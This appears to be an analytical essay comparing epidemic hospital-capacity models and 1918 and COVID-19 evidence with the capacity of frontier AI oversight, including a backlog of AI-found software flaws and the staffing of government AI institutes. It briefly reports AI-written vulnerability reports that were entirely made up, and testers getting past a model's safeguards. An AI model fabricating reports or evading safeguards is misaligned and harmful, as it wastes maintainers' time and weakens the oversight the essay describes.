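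A longer lockdown can lead to more deaths. In South East England, also with R0 = 1.5, 1.17 per cent of the population dies if the lockdown ends at about a fifth of the trigger level, compared with 1.00 per cent if it ends at half. The earlier reopening allows a second wave that triggers another lockdown, which happens to come when the population is close to herd immunity and a lockdown prevents a lot of overshoot. A small change in the rule can therefore change the number of deaths for reasons that nobody could see from the number of occupied beds.

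Hospital triggers also respond late. When a lockdown begins, many people have already caught the virus but are not yet ill enough for hospital, so the number of patients keeps rising for a while. The trigger therefore has to be set below capacity, and further below for a faster-spreading disease. Chance makes a safe trigger harder to set. When Van Yperen and colleagues set the trigger 5 per cent below the level their equations gave as safe, most simulated epidemics with R0 = 2 still exceeded capacity.

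### How many deaths come from full hospitals

Report 9 and the trigger model leave out deaths from overload. *COVID-19 pandemic control* (Charpentier, Elie and colleagues, 2020) includes them in a model based on French data, with an R0 of 3.3 and intensive-care beds for 2 people in every 10,000. In the model, one in five patients with a bed dies, and a patient without one cannot recover and dies after half a day on average unless a bed becomes free.

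In this model, if France does nothing, 96 per cent of people catch the virus, intensive care is overwhelmed for about 60 days, and 9.8 people in every 1,000 die. The best lockdown, which must keep intensive care within capacity, lowers infections to 73 per cent and deaths to 1.7 per 1,000. Deaths fall by a much larger proportion than infections, which is consistent with most of the benefit coming from having enough beds.

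Charpentier and colleagues write that half of the deaths in the uncontrolled epidemic occur while intensive care is full. The shortage of beds should cause fewer than half, since some of these patients would have died even with a bed. Yet their table implies that it causes roughly three-quarters. Under the lockdown, about 0.23 per cent of infected people die, and at that rate the uncontrolled epidemic would have killed 2.2 people per 1,000 instead of 9.8. It is hard to see how both the half and the three-quarters can be right. In any case, the result depends heavily on the assumption that hardly anyone survives without a bed.

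Andersson and colleagues cite an estimate that distancing could save 630,000 lives in the United States by keeping intensive care from being overwhelmed. That is well below the 2.2 million deaths that Report 9 predicted without counting the extra deaths overload would cause.

The best lockdown in Charpentier and colleagues' model of France is much like filling the box. It cuts contacts by 80 per cent within days, keeps intensive care at capacity for about a year, and then ends gradually. They also modelled adding 50 per cent more beds after two months. Restrictions could then be much lighter, with social contact at about 65 per cent of normal after 200 days instead of less than 50 per cent. Fewer people died in total, but more of them died early. If a vaccine had arrived sooner than expected, the country with more beds would have had more deaths by then, because it had let the virus spread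 faster.

### Why the limit looks like a cliff

The models disagree about the importance of the limit largely because they make different assumptions about harm on either side of it:

| Model | Harm below the limit | Harm above the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Miclo and colleagues | None | Not allowed at any price |
| Andersson and colleagues | None | Proportional to the excess |
| Charpentier and colleagues | One in five intensive-care patients dies | Patients without a bed die almost at once; the best policy may not exceed the limit |
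| Ferguson and colleagues | Half of critical-care patients die | Same death rate as below |
| Van Yperen and colleagues | Constant death rate in hospital | Same death rate as below |

In the town, 399 people died even though there was a bed for everyone. The assumption that infections below hospital capacity do no harm leaves out such deaths. It implies that a government gains nothing by reducing infections further once it is safely under capacity, when staying under capacity may remove only one cause of death.

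Most of these models also use a single number for capacity. Miclo and colleagues defended this for COVID-19 by arguing that most countries were short of one thing, respirators. But *Adapting hospital capacity to meet changing demands during the COVID-19 pandemic* estimates that England's tightest constraint in the spring of 2020 was critical-care nurses, followed by beds and junior doctors. England also raised its capacity during the first wave, partly by using private hospitals and bringing back former staff. A hospital that runs short of nurses can assign each nurse more patients, so care may get worse for everyone well before anyone is turned away.

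Some newer work, such as *Transforming pandemic influenza antiviral stockpiling using a capacity-based approach*, includes zones of severe strain and crisis below the point at which the hospital system collapses. In that paper's simulations, restrictions cut peak admissions from at least 400,000 a day to at most 145,000, just under the collapse point of about 150,000. Hospitals are still in serious trouble at that level, and a further reduction would help them. In a model with a single hard limit, the same restrictions would be a complete success.

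For "only if" to be literally true, even a small overflow would have to be as harmful as a much larger one. Suppose the town's hospital collapsed as soon as it had one patient too many, and 90 per cent of all severely ill patients then died, with or without a bed. About 717 people would die whether the beds were 40 per cent or 80 per cent short, and a measure that only halved the overflow would save nobody. The absolute limit of Miclo and colleagues has the same effect on policy, because under it one patient too many is as unacceptable as a thousand.

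## What 1918 and COVID-19 showed about temporary measures

According to the models, a measure that ends after a few weeks should lower the peak of an epidemic much more than the total number of infections. Many of them also assume that deaths jump once hospitals are full. American cities in the autumn of 1918 provided something close to an experiment on the prediction about peaks and totals, and hospital records from 2020 provide evidence on the assumption about deaths. COVID-19 also showed how much doctors and scientists can do with extra time, a benefit that most of the models leave out.

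### American cities in the autumn of 1918

The 1918 influenza pandemic killed between 550,000 and 675,000 Americans, most of them in a wave that began around Boston in late August and moved west. Cities closed schools, theatres and churches and banned public gatherings, typically for about four weeks, and then reopened. Nobody had an effective vaccine, and doctors could offer little beyond good nursing, so delaying infections by a few weeks did little good in itself. Researchers can therefore use 1918 to study how lifting a measure affects total deaths, but they can learn little from it about the value of hospital beds.

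*Public health interventions and epidemic intensity during the 1918 influenza pandemic* (Hatchett, Mecher and Lipsitch, 2007) compares 17 cities. Cities that acted early had peak weekly death rates about 50 per cent lower than cities that acted late or not at all, but total deaths only about 20 per cent lower. The cities that acted early were also more likely to have a large second wave after they relaxed their measures.

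Bootsma and Neil Ferguson, who later led Report 9, published *The effect of public health measures on the 1918 influenza pandemic* in the same week. They fitted a transmission model to 16 cities and estimated what would have happened without any measures. Early action cut transmission by up to half, but total deaths fell by only 10 to 30 per cent. *Social distancing helped some cities endure 1918 pandemic* (CIDRAP News, 2007) reports their explanation that the measures blocked transmission so well that many residents were still susceptible when the measures ended. Ferguson told Scientific American that the cities were largely "just delaying the inevitable", because about half the population has to fall ill before the virus stops spreading.

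A threshold of one half corresponds to an R0 of 2. In the SIR model, a temporary measure can then prevent at most 37 per cent of infections. The estimate of 10 to 30 per cent is below that maximum, as expected for cities that had to guess when to close and reopen.

The largest of the early studies was Markel, Lipman and colleagues' *Nonpharmaceutical Interventions Implemented by US Cities During the 1918-1919 Influenza Pandemic* (2007). It covered 43 cities with 23 million inhabitants over 24 weeks, during which influenza and pneumonia killed 115,340 more people than usual. The researchers counted the days between each city's death rate reaching twice the normal level and its first measure, then compared the faster half of the cities with the slower half. In its worst week, the typical fast city had 68 excess deaths per 100,000 people, 46 per cent fewer than the typical slow city's 126. Over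 the whole period it had 451, which was 22 per cent fewer than the slow city's 580.

Markel and colleagues also found that deaths peaked later in cities that acted early. This was their strongest correlation, but it is partly an artefact of counting the time to the peak from the day of the first measure. A city that acted later had a shorter time to the peak even if its epidemic was no different.

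Influenza reached the neighbouring cities of Minneapolis and St Paul at about the same time, which makes them useful to compare. Minneapolis closed schools and banned gatherings in the first half of October, while St Paul stayed largely open into November. Minneapolis lost 267 people per 100,000 and St Paul lost 413. However, one comparison is weak evidence, and Grand Rapids, Michigan, which had the fewest deaths of the 43 cities, acted later than most.

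### How far the studies disagree

Correia, Luck and Verner (2022), in *Pandemics Depress the Economy, Public Health Interventions Do Not*, extended the data to 46 cities. They compared 18 cities that both acted faster than the median and kept more measures in place for longer with the other 28. The 18 cities acted on average a day and a half after deaths had doubled, and the other 28 after twelve days. Peak deaths were about 50 per cent lower in the 18 cities and total deaths 24 to 34 per cent lower, after adjusting for factors such as population density, health spending and earlier influenza deaths.

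The upper end of that range, a fall of 34 per cent, is surprisingly high. It is close to the maximum for an R0 of 2, even though the comparison cities had measures of their own. Either the fast cities timed their closures almost perfectly, or R0 was lower than 2 (at 1.5 the maximum is 43 per cent), or the two groups differed in ways that the adjustments did not cover.

Robert Barro, an economist at Harvard, reached a more sceptical conclusion in *Non-Pharmaceutical Interventions and Mortality in U.S. Cities during the Great Influenza Pandemic* (2020). Cities may have closed for longer because more people were dying, which would hide some of the benefit of closing. Barro tried to correct for this by using each city's distance from Boston, since distant cities had more warning and adopted more measures for a reason unrelated to how deadly their own epidemics were. He used distance and whether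 the city had a powerful mayor to predict how many measures each of 45 cities would take, then checked whether the predicted measures were associated with fewer deaths.

The measures were clearly associated with a flatter curve. In the average city, the worst week was 4.6 times as deadly as the average week, and a typical increase in measures lowered that ratio by 1.1. The same increase lowered total deaths by about 8 per cent, which is statistically indistinguishable from no effect. Barro suggests that the measures may have been too short, since school closures and bans on gatherings each lasted 36 days on average, or that they may mostly have postponed deaths.

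Barro's findings conflict less with those of Correia and colleagues than they seem to. Correia and colleagues compared two groups of cities that differed by 77 days of measures, counting two measures on the same day as two days. On Barro's estimate, a difference of that size would lower total deaths by about 13 per cent, with a margin of error from 37 per cent fewer deaths to 10 per cent more. His estimate is therefore consistent with both the reduction that Correia and colleagues found and no reduction at all. He also warns that distance from Boston may be too weak a predictor to make his result on total deaths reliable.

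| Study | Cities | Peak deaths | Total deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hatchett and colleagues | 17 | About 50% lower with early action | About 20% lower |
| Bootsma and Ferguson | 16 | No single estimate | 10–30% lower than with no measures |
| Markel and colleagues | 43 | 46% lower in faster cities | 22% lower |
| Correia and colleagues | 46 | About 50% lower | 24–34% lower |
| Barro | 45 | Clearly lower relative to the average week | Slightly lower, possibly unchanged |

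All five analyses use overlapping cities and much the same records, so their agreement about the peak is weaker evidence than five independent results would be. In *Public Health Interventions and Mortality during the 1918 Influenza Pandemic*, Buckles, Coleman and Price used different evidence, drawn from millions of handwritten death certificates read by computer. They found four smaller cities in Ohio and Massachusetts that took no measures that autumn, and compared each with a weighted average of similar cities in the same state that did act. Peak deaths in the four were 126, 107, 97 and 19 per cent higher than in their comparison cities. In two of the four comparisons, the comparison cities later had some, but not all, of the deaths they had at first avoided.

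Other records also suggest that the measures did more than postpone deaths. If they had only postponed deaths, cities with a mild autumn should have suffered more in later waves. Markel and colleagues found no such pattern in early 1919 or early 1920, but their comparison would miss the many second peaks that came within the autumn wave.

### Explanations other than the measures

Some cities may have been healthier before the pandemic. Acuna-Soto, Viboud and Chowell (2011), in *Influenza and Pneumonia Mortality in 66 Large Cities in the United States*, found that cities with high pneumonia death rates before the pandemic also tended to have high ones during it. Correia and colleagues and Barro both adjusted for earlier deaths, but Markel and colleagues did not. Western cities also had more time to prepare and may have faced a weaker virus, but Correia and colleagues found similar results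 when they adjusted for longitude or left out the westernmost cities.

The historical record is also uncertain. John Barry, a historian of the pandemic, disputed the data on two cities in *Comments on the nonpharmaceutical interventions in New York City and Chicago* (2007). He doubted that New York ever seriously enforced its quarantine, which Markel and colleagues had counted as 73 days of measures. Barro reran his main analysis with New York set to zero days, and the results hardly changed. No one knows how far people obeyed the orders, or how many stayed at home out of fear.

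Brundage and Shanks (2008) argue in *Deaths from Bacterial Pneumonia during 1918–19 Influenza Pandemic* that most victims died of bacterial infections that followed the influenza, and that closures may have saved lives by keeping sick people away from those bacteria, without much reducing the spread of the virus. If so, the number of deaths is a poor guide to the number of infections, and the apparent fit with the SIR model is partly luck.

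The pattern within each city is harder to attribute to other causes. Markel and colleagues found no city with a second peak while its first set of measures was still in force. Deaths fell after a city imposed measures and typically rose again after it lifted them. Denver imposed measures, lifted them and imposed them again. Its deaths peaked twice and totaled 631 per 100,000, well above the average of 500. Officials usually acted while deaths were rising, so some of the falls might have happened anyway. The rises after measures were lifted are much stronger evidence that the measures worked, and the model predicts such rises in a population that still has too little immunity.

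### Mortality in crowded hospitals

Hospitals could do little for influenza patients in 1918, so a shortage of beds made little difference to their survival. In 2020, intensive care could keep many COVID-19 patients alive, so a shortage of it could increase deaths. Researchers could also follow individual patients and check whether death rates jumped when hospitals reached full capacity or started climbing before then.

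Bravata and colleagues (2021) studied 8,516 COVID-19 patients in 88 US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals between March and August 2020. For each patient, they calculated the number of COVID-19 patients in the hospital's intensive-care unit as a percentage of the highest number it had during the study. Intensive-care patients treated when that figure was between 75 and 100 per cent died at nearly twice the rate of those treated when it was 25 per cent or lower. The death rate was no different between 25 and 50 per cent, and was 19 per cent higher between 50 and 75 per cent, though that increase could have been due to chance.

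The apparent bend in the curve does not show the limit of hospital capacity. A hospital at 100 per cent on this scale was at its own busiest level but may still have had empty beds.

Kadri and colleagues (2021) used a measure tied to the size of each hospital in *Association Between Caseload Surge and COVID-19 Survival in 558 U.S. Hospitals, March to August 2020*. They divided each hospital's monthly COVID-19 caseload, with sicker patients counting for more, by the number of beds it had before the pandemic. They then ranked all the hospital-months and compared the chances of death for 144,116 patients, adjusting for age, other illnesses and how sick the patients were:

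| Pressure on the hospital that month | Odds of dying, compared with the calmer half |
|---|---|
| 50th to 75th percentile | 1.11 |
| 75th to 90th | 1.24 |
| 90th to 95th | 1.42 |
| 95th to 99th | 1.59 |
| Above the 99th | 2.00 |

For a patient with a 15 per cent chance of dying in a calm month, doubling the odds raises that chance to about 26 per cent. The odds start to rise just above the median level of strain, when few hospitals can have been full, and there is no obvious jump. Kadri and colleagues estimated that strain might account for 5,868 of the 25,344 deaths, or nearly a quarter. On that estimate, the other patients would have died even without the strain.

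Israel's Ministry of Health had announced in advance that it thought hospitals could adequately treat 800 severely ill patients across the country. Rossman and colleagues (2021), in *Hospital load and increased COVID-19 related mortality in Israel*, used periods with fewer than 500 severe cases to predict how many patients would die given their age, sex and condition. When the number rose above 500 in September and October 2020, deaths within 14 days were 22 per cent higher than predicted. In a second surge around the turn of the year, they were 27 per cent higher. Care seems to have worsened well before the number of severe cases reached the official limit.

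Wilde and colleagues (2021) found a similar gradient in English intensive-care units. Patients admitted when more than 85 per cent of the beds suitable for ventilation were occupied had odds of dying about 23 per cent higher than those admitted when occupancy was between 45 and 85 per cent. Below 45 per cent, the odds were about 17 per cent lower than in that middle range, so patients did better in units less than half full than in busier units that still had spare beds.

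None of these studies could randomly assign patients to crowded hospitals. A crowded hospital may admit only the sickest people, who would be more likely to die anywhere. Adjusting for severity partly corrects for this, but the adjustments depend on what staff had time to record. Crowding was also worst in the spring of 2020, when doctors knew least about the disease. Their inexperience with it cannot be the whole explanation, because Kadri and colleagues found a stronger link between crowding and death in the summer than in the spring. In Israel, the more dangerous Alpha variant may have contributed to the second rise.

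If these results are even roughly right, the capacity line on the drawing should be a wide band. Crowding raises the risk for every patient, including those who have a bed, so deaths grow faster than the number of patients. If the number of severely ill people rises by half and each one's risk of dying rises by 22 per cent, as in Israel, deaths rise by 83 per cent. Any reduction in crowding would then save lives, even if demand stayed above the official limit, and a further reduction below the limit would save more. This evidence counts against the strict form of "only if" and against the bed-limit models in which infections do no harm until the last bed is taken.

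### What people did with the time

In the spring of 2020, 44 American states told people to stay at home, for 49.5 days on average. Jalali, Peterson and Galbadage (2020), in *Early COVID-19 Interventions Failed to Replicate 1918 St. Louis vs. Philadelphia Outcomes*, compared four of them. New York acted late, and its hospitals reached capacity in April. California, Florida and Texas acted before the virus had spread far and avoided a large first wave, but by the end of June all three were recording more new cases than ever before. (Wider testing accounts for some of that increase.)

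Jalali and colleagues regard this as a failure to repeat the success of St Louis, which closed early in 1918 and had far fewer deaths than Philadelphia. They have a point about total infections, because the three states had built up little immunity and faced much the same epidemic when they reopened. But a Texan who fell ill in July had a better chance of surviving than a New Yorker who fell ill in April. In the veterans' hospitals that Bravata and colleagues studied, 25 per cent of the COVID-19 patients admitted in April died, compared with less than 13 per cent of those admitted in July and August.

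Some of that improvement came from younger patients and less crowded wards. But Horwitz and colleagues (2021) found that mortality among 5,121 patients at a New York hospital system still fell from 25.6 per cent in March 2020 to 7.6 per cent in August after adjusting for age, other illnesses and severity on arrival. Doctors had learned, among other things, to lay patients on their fronts and to be slower to put them on ventilators.

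The clearest gain came from dexamethasone, a cheap steroid. In RECOVERY, a British trial that began in March 2020, researchers randomly assigned 2,104 hospital patients to receive the drug and 4,321 to usual care alone. They announced the result on 16 June. Among patients on ventilators, 29.3 per cent of those given the drug died within 28 days, compared with 41.4 per cent of the others. Among patients who needed oxygen but no ventilator, the figures were 23.3 and 26.2 per cent. Patients who needed neither did not benefit, and may have done slightly worse.

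The trial was randomised, so confounding is not a serious worry. For every 1,000 people who needed a ventilator after the announcement instead of before it, about 120 more could survive, even with the same number of beds and infections. In the previous two sections' models, a measure that only moved the epidemic from April to July would have saved almost nobody.

Finding the treatment depended on widespread infection as well as delay. The researchers needed thousands of patients to test the drug, and they had them because Britain was in the middle of a severe epidemic. Countries with few cases could then use the result. If every country had suppressed the virus as well as those countries did, the trial would have taken much longer.

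Vaccines made delay even more valuable. When the 1918 studies appeared in 2007, Lipsitch told CIDRAP News that the main benefit of slowing transmission was time to develop a vaccine, and that "anything else is just delay". New Zealand kept the virus out for most of 2020 and 2021. By the time Omicron spread there in early 2022, about nine in ten people over 12 had received two doses, so most New Zealanders were vaccinated before they were exposed to the virus.

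Hong Kong had also kept infections very low for two years and had plenty of vaccine, but only about half of its residents over 60 had received two doses when Omicron arrived. Smith and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 Mortality and Vaccine Coverage*, counted 5,906 deaths there between early January and 21 March 2022. Of those who died, 96 per cent were over 60, and most of that group had not received a single dose. New Zealand, with about two-thirds of Hong Kong's population, had recorded a few hundred deaths by the end of that month. Both places had delayed widespread infection for a similar length of time, but Hong Kong had left many of the people most at risk unprotected.

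Delay can occasionally help even if nobody uses the time well. Australia kept influenza out throughout 1918 with a strict maritime quarantine, and the disease arrived only in early 1919. Barro reports that it killed 0.3 per cent of Australians, compared with an average of 1.4 per cent across 48 countries. The virus may have become milder in the meantime. Correia and colleagues cite the historian Alfred Crosby, who thought that the virus weakened too slowly for a delay of two or three weeks to matter, and that a community had to keep it out for many weeks or months to benefit. That would help to explain why Australia gained much more from delay than American cities did.

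A few American communities also shut themselves off. The mining town of Gunnison, Colorado, turned away or quarantined visitors for about four months, and a naval base in San Francisco Bay did the same for two (Markel, Stern and colleagues, 2006, *Nonpharmaceutical Influenza Mitigation Strategies, US Communities, 1918–1920 Pandemic*). Neither had a death during that time. The researchers could not prove that isolation was the reason, and both places had unusual advantages in geography or discipline.

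### The infections that came back

Measures against COVID-19 also suppressed other diseases, and delaying some of them made the next outbreak worse. Respiratory syncytial virus (RSV) infects almost every child by age two and is a common cause of hospital admission in babies. It circulates every year, so the susceptible share of the population normally hovers around 1/R0. Real populations, unlike the one in the basic SIR model, keep gaining susceptible people as babies are born and older people's immunity fades. If restrictions stop the virus for long enough to raise the susceptible share by a fifth, each case will infect about 1.2 others once the restrictions end, and the virus will spread quickly.

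Baker and colleagues predicted this kind of rebound in 2020, in *The impact of COVID-19 nonpharmaceutical interventions on the future dynamics of endemic infections*. One had already begun in Western Australia. Foley and colleagues (2021) found that RSV detections in children there fell by 98 per cent in the winter of 2020. The virus then returned in the southern spring and summer, when it is normally rare, and the outbreak grew larger than a typical winter peak. The infected children had a median age of 18 months, compared with 7 to 12 months in earlier years, as expected if the outbreak included many children whose first infection had been delayed.

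In the autumn of 2022, RSV returned early to the United States and filled many children's hospitals. Cases that would normally have been spread over several winters came close together, so the restrictions that had slowed COVID-19 helped make the RSV wave steeper. This is the closest parallel in the epidemic record to the overhang that worries writers on AI. But restrictions did not always lead to a rebound. The influenza lineage B/Yamagata seems to have disappeared, and laboratories have confirmed no naturally occurring case since March 2020.

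Even for RSV, it is not clear that the delay did more harm than good. The virus is most dangerous in the first months of life, and many of the children who escaped it in 2020 were past that age when they caught it. But babies born just before the rebound faced a larger outbreak at the most dangerous age, and their mothers, who had also gone without recent infections, probably passed on fewer antibodies.

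## What oversight demand and capacity mean for frontier AI

Oversight work has no common unit of capacity like the intensive-care bed. One software flaw may need an afternoon from the only volunteer who understands the code, while a misbehaving agent may need a dozen investigators at once. Even so, figures from 2026 show that demand for one kind of oversight work, repairing the software flaws that AI finds, has gone well over capacity. For most other kinds, the figures show only that the teams are small.

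### Work that comes with each advance and work that grows with use

When a company trains a more capable model, somebody has to test whether it can help a user make a weapon or break into a network, because results for the previous model no longer settle the question. This takes a lot of labour, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. A model's performance depends on the tools and instructions around it, so evaluators have to try many set-ups to find the most it can do. They also read hundreds of pages of the model's written reasoning to check whether it solved a problem by brute force or failed only because the question was faulty. IFP expects many tests to last for years once built, so not all of this work has to be repeated for each model.

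A more capable model can also create work on problems unrelated to AI. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but kept it from the public because the company feared the model could find and exploit security flaws in the world's networks. These flaws already existed, but few people could find them easily, so there was less pressure to fix them.

Other oversight work grows with use, because each agent a company deploys needs watching and more agents mean more incidents to investigate. This demand would keep rising for a while even if capabilities stopped improving, because businesses and public agencies are still putting existing models to work. Demand can also exceed capacity because capacity falls. The US Department of Agriculture no longer had the staff to keep a person involved in what its AI systems do, according to an IT official there (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in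 the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*).

A slowdown directly reduces the testing that new models require, but it does much less to reduce the oversight that agents already in use require. It may also come too late to prevent some of the work that past advances created. Seven months after Anthropic announced Mythos, the company's models were still finding thousands of flaws in old software. Newer models found some of them, but a pause in May would not have stopped Mythos from finding more.

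### Why the overseers cannot stand in for one another

Several groups share this work. Safety teams inside AI companies test models during development and monitor them afterwards. Independent evaluators, such as the non-profit METR, test some of the same models. Government institutes run similar tests with national security in mind, and auditors check whether a company follows its own safety rules. Software flaws mostly go to maintainers, who look after a piece of software and decide which changes to accept. Many maintainers of open-source software, which anyone can use and modify, are volunteers.

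A region that runs short of hospital beds can move patients to a neighboring region. Oversight work is much harder to move, partly because it depends on knowledge that takes years to build. An anthrax expert cannot repair the Linux kernel, and a good programmer who has never seen a project's code may not know whether an apparent flaw in it is dangerous.

Limited access is another obstacle to oversight. Company staff can examine a model's training, but The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute receive no information about how the top models are trained. The institute claims "privileged access" to companies' development approaches, so access may be better for some models than for others. According to IFP, the US agency that defends critical infrastructure still had no access to Mythos weeks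 after its release. Amodei has proposed placing outside evaluators inside companies to improve access.

People who find a problem may also lack the power to fix it. The British institute can tell a company that its safeguards fail, but it cannot order the company to fix them. The US testing centre apparently tested Mythos days before the government blocked access to the model, yet Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says the decision came from a struggle among presidential advisers in which those tests had little influence. And some work loses its value if the wrong people do it. If a company lent its safety staff to its auditor, the audit would no longer be independent.

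The British and American centres share some of their work. They have agreed to exchange research and tests, and NIST, the US standards agency that houses the American centre, lists a joint evaluation among its recent work. Money can also buy some kinds of labour quickly. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) notes that Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch flaws that Mythos had found. But those contractors worked on the bank's systems and did not help volunteers with the same problem.

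Oversight capacity is more like a series of steps than a pool of hospital beds, because the slowest step limits the whole process. If reviewers can confirm 200 flaws a week but maintainers can repair only 20, hiring more reviewers just moves the backlog from review to repair. For a slowdown to keep demand under capacity, it would have to be slow enough for the slowest step to keep up, or someone would have to increase that step's capacity.

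### The queue of unrepaired software flaws

The clearest sign of overload is a queue that keeps growing. The best record of such a queue comes from Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for using Mythos to find flaws in software, including open-source software, and get them fixed. Claude models first identify possible flaws. Outside security firms then try to reproduce them, judge how serious they are and write reports for the maintainers. Anthropic also sends some possible flaws to maintainers without this outside review, sometimes because the maintainers ask for them. A maintainer then has to decide whether the flaw is real, write a patch and release it.

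Coopersmith (2026) copied the May totals to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and Anthropic (2026) has since published the November totals. The May count of candidates comes from Anthropic's progress report, *Project Glasswing* (2026).

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
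| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported, not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between these dates, reports grew by about 150 a week and known patches by about 23 a week. At that rate of patching, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the reports open in November, even if no new ones arrived.

Findings also wait in a queue before they reach maintainers. By November the security firms had confirmed 6,009 flaws, but only 1,862 of their findings had reached maintainers. Some of the others were duplicates or problems that a project would not fix, but Anthropic acknowledges that many real flaws are waiting because nobody has had time to report them. Roughly 28,000 other candidates had not gone through a firm or straight to a maintainer. Anthropic calls human review "the rate limiting step".

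These figures come from the company that makes the product, and two security specialists have questioned them. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, disputes that Mythos finds flaws better than other models and considers it odd that so few had been patched. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found that the dashboard counted 421 patched flaws while Anthropic's detailed ledger showed 202. Anthropic has also revised its counts, and says in *About this dashboard* (2026) that the total number of reports fell from October to November because many turned out to be duplicates.

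Even so, the queue probably grew. Anthropic misses some patches that maintainers release quietly, and maintainers rightly reject some reports. But for the queue not to have grown, the missed patches and rejected reports together would have had to outnumber the recorded patches by more than five to one. By May, several maintainers had also told Anthropic that they were short of capacity, and some had asked it to send reports more slowly.

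Their request was a small attempt to flatten a curve. Its weakness is that holding back a report spares the maintainer work but leaves the flaw in the software, where somebody else with a similar model may find it. Garrity counted 18 flaws that had been patched before Anthropic reported them, so other people were finding some of the same ones.

Overload also lasts longer in this queue than in a hospital's. A patient who finds no bed recovers or dies, usually within weeks, so the shortage ends soon after new cases fall. But a software flaw remains a risk until somebody repairs it or people stop using the software. If new reports dropped below the rate of repair tomorrow, people would still be exposed to the old flaws until maintainers fixed them.

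The number of flaws is a poor measure of danger, however. Garrity found that, among flaws rated by both Claude and a maintainer, Claude rated 91.5 per cent as high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3 per cent that way. A queue of 4,458 flaws could contain a few hundred emergencies or a few thousand.

The time each report takes also varies, and it can increase as AI improves. Daniel Stenberg maintains curl, a data-transfer tool with billions of installations. Stenberg (2026), in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, describes a first wave of AI-written reports that were polite, confident and entirely made up. They wore him out, and in February 2026 curl stopped paying rewards for reports. Later reports were mostly accurate but came in large numbers, and an accurate report takes longer to assess than a made-up one. Each takes hours or days, mostly to work out whether a real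 bug is also a security risk. Fixing the bug is usually quick, so curl's capacity is limited mainly by the time this judgement takes.

Figures for the wider software industry suggest overload but do not measure it. Hendrix and Faler report that publicly disclosed flaws passed 100,000 for the year on 13 November, more than double the total for 2025, but this count measures only demand. They also mention outages at Microsoft, Apple, JPMorgan Chase and two US government agencies within about a week, which suggested that hurried patches were breaking things. If so, the quality of patching fell as its volume rose, much as care worsened in crowded hospitals.

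Some organisations have begun to ration or speed up their work on software flaws. The main US database of these flaws now fully processes only the riskiest entries, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. Slashdot's *AI Finds So Many Linux Bugs* (2026) reports that Canonical, the company behind the Ubuntu version of Linux, has moved to updates every two weeks. Faster updates get finished patches to users sooner but don't remove the work of writing them.

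### Testing time, staff and legal duties

There is no record of a comparable queue for AI model testing, perhaps because testing rarely produces one. A company can cut testing short to meet a release date. A shortage of testing capacity then results in shorter or shallower tests, which outsiders can rarely see.

The Financial Times reported in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025) that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups only days to evaluate its newest models, compared with several months for earlier ones. This is evidence of pressure, but it does not prove that the tests were too short, since better tools can speed up testing.

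The British institute has shown that a team can test models quickly. It published findings on Mythos six days after the model's announcement, though it may have had access for longer, and its testers got past the safeguards on a new version of ChatGPT in about six hours. But finding one way past the safeguards is much easier than establishing that there are no others.

The three best-known government bodies differ widely in size and power:

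| | Staff | Money | Power over developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Over 100 technical staff | £66 million a year | None |
| US testing centre | Less than a third of the UK institute's | About $15 million this year | None |
| EU AI Office | 71 in the two units closest to this work | – | Can demand information and access, and impose fines |

The government recently renamed the US centre from CAISI to CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It has agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. Its regular budget is only $10 million, and a loan supplies the rest of its funding. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, adds that the centre has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research.

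These numbers describe capacity and cannot by themselves show a shortage. Better evidence comes from IFP, which estimates that doing every task the US government has given the centre would cost $84 million a year, more than five times the centre's budget, and that a minimal version would cost $26 million. The full list includes hackathons and work on international standards, so a centre that did only testing could manage with less, but monitoring the field and running tests would still cost $13.7 million, excluding the development of new tests. The estimate is reasonable, but IFP wants the centre to have more money, and its comparison is between a budget and a plan, not a count of work left undone.

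Published staff figures for the EU AI Office vary because they cover different teams and dates. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts the evaluation unit at 36 people in July. The European Commission had earlier told a member of the European Parliament that the office had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in AI safety (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* (Politis) gives a figure of 71, which combines the safety and compliance units. The Commission expects about 40 more posts in 2027.

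On 24 August, three weeks after its powers took effect, the office sent developers its first formal requests for information. Forkast, a trade publication, reports that more than 30 companies received them, so the two units have roughly two people for each company's answers, and those people also have other work. A report by the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 supervisory staff by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*.

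More money would not fill these posts immediately. The British institute pays most of its staff no more than £145,000 a year, and many of them turned down packages worth millions at AI companies. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported in 2025 that the office had still not filled its lead scientific adviser post months after applications closed. Hospitals had a similar problem in 2020, when they could add beds more easily than nurses.

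New state laws in the United States will add to oversight demand. California already requires large developers to report serious incidents within 15 days, and New York will require it within 72 hours from January 2027, according to The Paypers in *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). These laws apply to only a few large companies, so the number of audits should be small, but it is unknown whether there will be enough qualified auditors by 2028. Meeting the reporting deadlines may also take staff time away from the response, since the people who understand an incident best are usually the ones trying to stop it.

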